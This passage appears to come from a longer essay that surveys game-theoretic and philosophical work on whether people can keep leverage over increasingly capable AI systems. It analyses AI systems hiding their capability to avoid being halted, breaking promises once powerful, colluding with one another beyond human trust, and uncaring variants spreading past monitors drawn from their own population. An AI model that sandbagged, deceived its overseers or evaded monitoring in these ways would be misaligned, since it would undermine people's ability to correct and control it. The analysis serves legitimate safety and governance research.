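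A system that cares somewhat about people might have less trouble. In the same example, Mohseni varied how independent the system would become and how much bargaining power it would have, and counted how often people would halt when both sides could have gained by continuing.

| System's care for people | Later situations in which people halt wastefully |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
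| 0.998 or more | none |

A care level of 0.8 makes things worse because the system is generous while it is weak. It leaves people all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose by letting it grow, and 0.8 isn't enough to keep it generous once it can do fifty times as much with those resources. (The percentages count points on a grid, so they aren't probabilities.)

A binding promise would avoid the waste at any level of care, but something has to hold the system to it. People might, for instance, install a device that cuts the system's power if it breaks its word. The device would still have to work years later, when the system may be able to outthink the device's designers. The terms of the promise will also reflect which side is stronger when the two sides bargain over them. Mohseni concludes that a commitment is most likely to work if people obtain it while they can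 still halt development.

People also have to know when to halt, and the threat of a halt gives a capable system a reason to look less capable. Suppose a system would gain 10 if people let it continue and would lose 2 by hiding its ability, and evaluators catch half of all attempts to hide. Hiding then brings an average gain of 5, which is more than the loss of 2, so the system hides. A system that cares about people has the same incentive if it values continuing, so a system caught hiding its ability may not be hostile. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

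### Would the system keep its word?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that any such promise would hold. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, published on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems are unlikely to acquire anything like human honour. People often keep promises to partners who have nothing more to give them, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is an accident of how we evolved. The benefits of a good reputation come far in the future, and natural selection could not easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake. It could more easily produce people with a general distaste for cheating. Developers shape AI systems by a very different process, so there is little reason to expect the same accident.

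If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, Gauthier's hope that fair dealing would leave a lasting disposition behind depends partly on a trait peculiar to humans. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about keeping and breaking promises, so they may pick up more of our honour than the comparison with evolution suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems may keep deals, especially if developers train them to talk like honourable people. They expect this to fail in a superintelligent successor, which they think the weaker system cannot bind. They point out that most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four. Neither side can test this prediction, because such successors don't exist yet.

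Their argument about verification is stronger, because it applies even if some systems are perfectly honourable. They imagine a buyer considering a used car worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The price is $8,000, so the buyer should pay only if the chance that it works is above 80 percent. An honest seller can't convince the buyer by insisting that the car works, since a dishonest one would say the same.

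In the example from Mohseni's model, people would need to be about 97 percent sure that the system would keep its promise of a fifth of the resources before relying on it, because their welfare is 0.84 now and would fall to 0.13 if the system cheated. If the system promised half the resources, they would need to be only about 83 percent sure, because their welfare would rise to 0.99 if it kept the promise. But a system that intends to cheat can promise half as easily as a fifth, so a more generous promise isn't more believable.

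Yudkowsky and Soares describe a system that has every reason to want a deal, because a reckless developer is two months from building a rival that would destroy both the system and humanity. The system offers to stop the rival and share the future with people. It might sincerely intend to do so and still be wrong about what it will choose once it is far more capable. It could offer tools for inspecting its workings, but people would have to trust the tools.

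Very capable systems might solve this problem among themselves. In 2014, researchers at MIRI published work on programs that could read each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different languages. People can't read an AI system this way, let alone the successor it will become. So AI systems might be able to trust one another but not win people's trust. Their coalition could then be much more stable than the alliance of men that Hume thought women could break with their charm.

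People can trust a deal more easily if the system has to perform first. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggested in *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) that developers could pay systems that have their own goals but are still too weak to take over, for example in return for revealing those goals. The system then has to trust people to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that people should deserve this trust. They consider it wrong, whether or not ChatGPT is conscious, that some users in 2024 promised it $2,000 for a better answer with no intention of paying. Still, paying a weak system for its help now doesn't determine how a much stronger one will act later.

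### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson would rely on law. In a 2009 blog post, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't expect to have many skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who are law-abiding enough to respect their property. Hanson thinks people could have a long and prosperous future if robots keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves.

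The argument depends heavily on that condition. AI systems that traded with one another would themselves benefit from secure property, and a system that seized a pensioner's shares might alarm every other owner. The law would then protect people because the strong still need one another, which is also why the providers' rule in Vanderschraaf's game protected their helpless neighbours.

But the providers could leave permanently inactive people out of their rule without weakening it among themselves, and AI systems could likewise leave people out of their property law. American settlers had fairly secure property against one another while they were taking Native land. Excluding people would be harder if their property was tied to that of the AI systems, for instance through shares and loans, because cancelling people's claims would then make everyone else's less secure.

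Even a law that every AI system obeyed would protect only what people own. Suppose a retired couple have $40,000 a year and spend $10,000 of it on food and energy. If AI systems bid those prices up fivefold, the same food and energy would cost $50,000, which the couple couldn't afford, although nobody had broken the law. A neighbour who owned a power station would profit from the higher energy prices. Someone who owned nothing would depend on tax-funded support or charity.

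### Giving AI systems something to lose

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would extend existing human law to AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they expect that AI systems with human-level abilities will by default pursue goals that people don't want, and that the resulting conflict could become catastrophically violent. In the 2024 version of the article, they propose giving AI systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They defend these rights on the grounds of human safety, not AI welfare.

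A system that can't own anything has little to lose by attacking people. Suppose a system has the right to keep what it earns, and trade with people adds 10 units a year to what it could make alone. An attack would gain it 60 units once and end the trade. The system does at least as well by trading if its discount factor is 0.83 or more. Without the right to keep what it earns, it gains nothing from trade and does better to attack, however patient it is. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the way economic ties promote peace between countries, where the gains from trade far exceed the gains from war.

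This protection weakens as the system becomes more independent. If trade adds only 2 units a year, restraint requires a discount factor of about 0.97. If trade adds nothing because the system can make everything itself, the right to trade gives it no reason for restraint. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted by Mohseni). Their proposal is therefore a way to make the most of a system's need for humans while that need lasts.

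Property rights might also shorten that time. Ana bought her van with money she earned from selling apples, and Ben had helped her earn some of it. An AI system that could keep its earnings might likewise buy robots and power stations, and stop needing the people who had paid it. Governments could limit what AI systems may own, but tighter limits would leave the systems with less to lose.

### Who enforces the law?

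Suppose a court orders a very capable AI system to return land it has taken. If people can force it to comply, they still have leverage, and the law helps them act together when each person alone might hope that somebody else would resist. If they can't, they may win in court and still lose their land, as the Cherokee did after winning their case in the Supreme Court. Mohseni argues that the enforcer must then be either another AI system or a constraint inside the system itself. Another AI system will act for people only if it cares about them, and he counts an internal constraint as a form of alignment. In either case, people are relying on what some AI system has learned to care about.

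The law could still be useful. A system might care about obeying the law without caring much about people, and developers might find obedience to law easier to teach than concern for people, since they could point to statutes and past cases. But people would then depend on the law's protections, and a system with enough influence could get those changed.

Human institutions could fail people in a similar way without any AI system breaking the law. As Mohseni reports, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states, economies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they relied on people's work and thinking. Suppose a government raises 80 units a year by taxing wages and 20 by taxing data centres. A general strike would cost it 80% of its income. If wages later bring in 10 units and data centres 390, the same strike would cost it 2.5%, and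 the government would have less reason to listen to the strikers.

Oil-rich states offer some evidence for this. Mohseni cites research by the political scientist Michael Ross finding that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Norway, however, has remained a democracy for more than fifty years since it found oil. So existing institutions can survive the loss of one kind of dependence. But Norway's soldiers, judges and tax officials are still Norwegians, and a government that ignored an election would need their help. If AI systems did those jobs, the outcome would depend on whether they refused to help.

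### Training a system to care

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, written by Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith and three colleagues. They observe that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others, including soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. They ask Claude to refuse to help such people, as a conscientious soldier or official might.

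They also want Claude to be honest and to care about the people it deals with and humanity as a whole. During the current stage of AI development, they also want it not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. They argue that oversight is needed because training is imperfect, and a model could end up with bad values without anyone noticing, including the model itself. If a model rejects oversight anyway, they hope it will still treat people decently. None of this depends on what those people can do for Claude in return.

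Trained-in care therefore replaces need instead of extending it. Mohseni distinguishes the two by asking whether people would still be better off than before AI if the system didn't care about them at all. If they would, exchange is enough, but if not, the relationship is good for them only because the system cares about them.

A constitution describes what a company wants its model to be like, but training may not produce such a model. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, think that language models already have a good analytical grasp of morality but act on it very inconsistently, and that nobody yet knows how to make them do so reliably.

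A system can also learn to care about the wrong thing. Developers who can't measure people's welfare directly might train it on how satisfied people say they are. Mohseni calculates that if this measure reflects changes in welfare at only half their true size, a system with a care level of 0.9 for the measure bargains like one with a care level of 0.82 for people themselves. If the measure reflects changes at only a tenth of their true size, the equivalent care level for people falls to 0.47.

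### Teaching a system to reason about agreements

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose teaching AI systems to act as the people affected would have agreed if they had been able to negotiate. Simulating a negotiation every time would be slow and take a lot of computation, so a system should follow ordinary rules in ordinary cases and simulate one only when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. For example, a town might ban noise after 10 pm. If every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, a system that understood why the rule exists could allow an exception.

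Researchers tested four models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator it can't reach. In half the cases, everyone involved would benefit if the agent broke a common rule. Models told to apply rules used little computation but often got these harder cases wrong. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but used the most computation. Models told to choose either method fell in between, mostly using rules for the easy cases and bargaining more often for the hard ones.

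The researchers themselves decided which answers were correct, and they changed only the models' instructions. Training models to reason this way has so far only been proposed. A correct answer shows that a model can work out what people would agree to, but not that it would act on that answer if doing so would seriously set back its own goals.

The definition of an agreement matters too. Levine and colleagues define a contract as an arrangement that self-interested parties join because each expects to do better than under its best outside option, provided there is no deception, manipulation or coercion. Suppose Ana can gain $5 a week by filling the lane with crates, and Ben, who makes $60 a week with the lane open, would make $20 with it blocked. If blocking the lane counts as Ana's outside option, bargaining starts from $5 for her and $20 for him. Together they make $35 a week more with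 the lane open than with it blocked. If they split that gain evenly, Ben pays Ana $22.50 a week for a lane he used to use for free.

Ana could be an AI system that followed this reasoning perfectly. Calling the blockage coercion would avoid the result, but only by first assuming that Ben is entitled to use the lane. So despite its name, the main version of the proposal is closer to contractarianism than to contractualism. Levine and colleagues say in a note that much of their approach would also work with Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject. That version would protect Ben better, because it counts what he would lose rather than what he could offer.

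### Would caring systems lose out?

Even if developers succeed in making a system that cares about people, they will also make other systems, and companies will copy some and retire others. Mohseni asks which kinds would spread if each variant grew in proportion to the resources it kept. A caring variant leaves people some share of what it controls, and an uncaring one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect an uncaring variant with some probability and take away part of its resources. The uncaring variants spread when

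chance of detection × fraction taken away < share that caring variants leave people

Suppose caring variants leave people 20 percent of what they have, and uncaring variants lose half of what they have if monitors catch them. If monitors catch 30 percent of uncaring variants, uncaring variants as a group lose 15 percent on average, so they keep 85 percent while caring variants keep 80. By Mohseni's growth equation, uncaring variants would then grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 92 periods. If monitors catch 50 percent, uncaring variants lose 25 percent on average and die out.

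The result depends on who does the monitoring. Suppose the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, and uncaring monitors report nobody. If all monitors were caring, they would catch 80 percent of uncaring variants. While uncaring variants are rare, their expected loss is close to 40 percent and their share of the population shrinks. Once they make up more than half the population, monitors catch too few of them and they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

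One very caring system would not make up for others that care too little. If several systems care about people, each would rather another supported them. In Mohseni's model, the systems that care most give the most, so they grow more slowly and control less and less over time. As long as at least one system with some resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to or below what they need to live as well as they did before AI.

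AI systems may not spread in this way. Developers now decide which models to copy, and customers decide which to pay for. If customers prefer a system that treats people well, a caring system can attract more resources even though it gives some away. Mohseni counts a lost customer or a developer's decision to retire a model as a sanction, so his result allows for this. He also notes that selection guided by developers is closer to domestication than to natural selection.

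However, these sanctions require power. Customers can punish an uncaring system only while it has a use for their money, and developers can retire it only while they control it. A caring system's restraint doesn't depend on needing people, but people may still need leverage to stop uncaring systems from replacing it. If people lose that leverage, other caring systems would have to police the uncaring ones, which again raises the question of who would monitor the systems doing the policing.

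### What would people and copyable beings owe each other?

If AI systems ever have claims of their own, people will have to ask what they may rightly do to keep their leverage over those systems. Rawls assumed Hume's circumstances of justice, which include rough equality of power. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider what would happen to his political theory if some AI systems were persons in his sense. Rawls's later work counts someone as a full member of society if they have two capacities. The first is a sense of justice, which includes both understanding fair terms and being moved to act on them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is good for oneself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires feelings or conscious experience. They don't think present AI systems have both capacities, and they expect that developers would have to build them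 in deliberately.

An artificial person could copy itself, merge the copies, restore itself from a backup, be in many places at once and perhaps exist indefinitely. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it is an open question whether it would be roughly equal to us in power, even if each copy had only ordinary human abilities. It would compete with us for energy but wouldn't need food or shelter, so the two sides might not depend on each other enough to make cooperation necessary. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that a god has no need to live in a city, and ask whether the same could be true of artificial persons.

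Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't conclude that justice would lapse, because a person's claims rest on the two capacities, and becoming stronger or weaker doesn't remove them. The content of the claims does change. Suppose 100 people and one artificial person divide 101 units of electricity equally, so that each gets 1. If the artificial person makes 99 copies of itself and each copy counts as a person, everyone's share falls to about half a unit, and the copies together hold half the electricity. Making copies would also win elections under one person, one vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think people would have to go back to deeper ideas of fairness and freedom to find rules suited to both kinds of person.

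On this view, people would keep their claims against artificial persons that no longer needed them. An artificial person would also, by definition, have a sense of justice that moved it to respect those claims. But the most powerful AI systems may not be persons in this sense. A system without a sense of justice could understand every argument in this debate and not be moved by any of them, and it is doubtful that it could owe people anything.

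People would also owe duties to artificial persons, and sooner, because for now people are the stronger party. They can copy an AI system, change its goals or switch it off. By Hume's test, an artificial person in that position would be one of his powerless creatures, and people would owe it gentle treatment but not justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar disagree, arguing that people can choose whether to create such a person but must respect its claims once it exists.

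These duties could conflict with the ways people hope to protect themselves. Retiring an uncaring variant is a sensible precaution if the variant is a tool, but if it is a person, retiring it may amount to killing someone for what they might do. Halting development needn't harm anyone who already exists. So people who want to keep their leverage without wronging anyone have reason to decide, before they build a new kind of system, how much power it should have.
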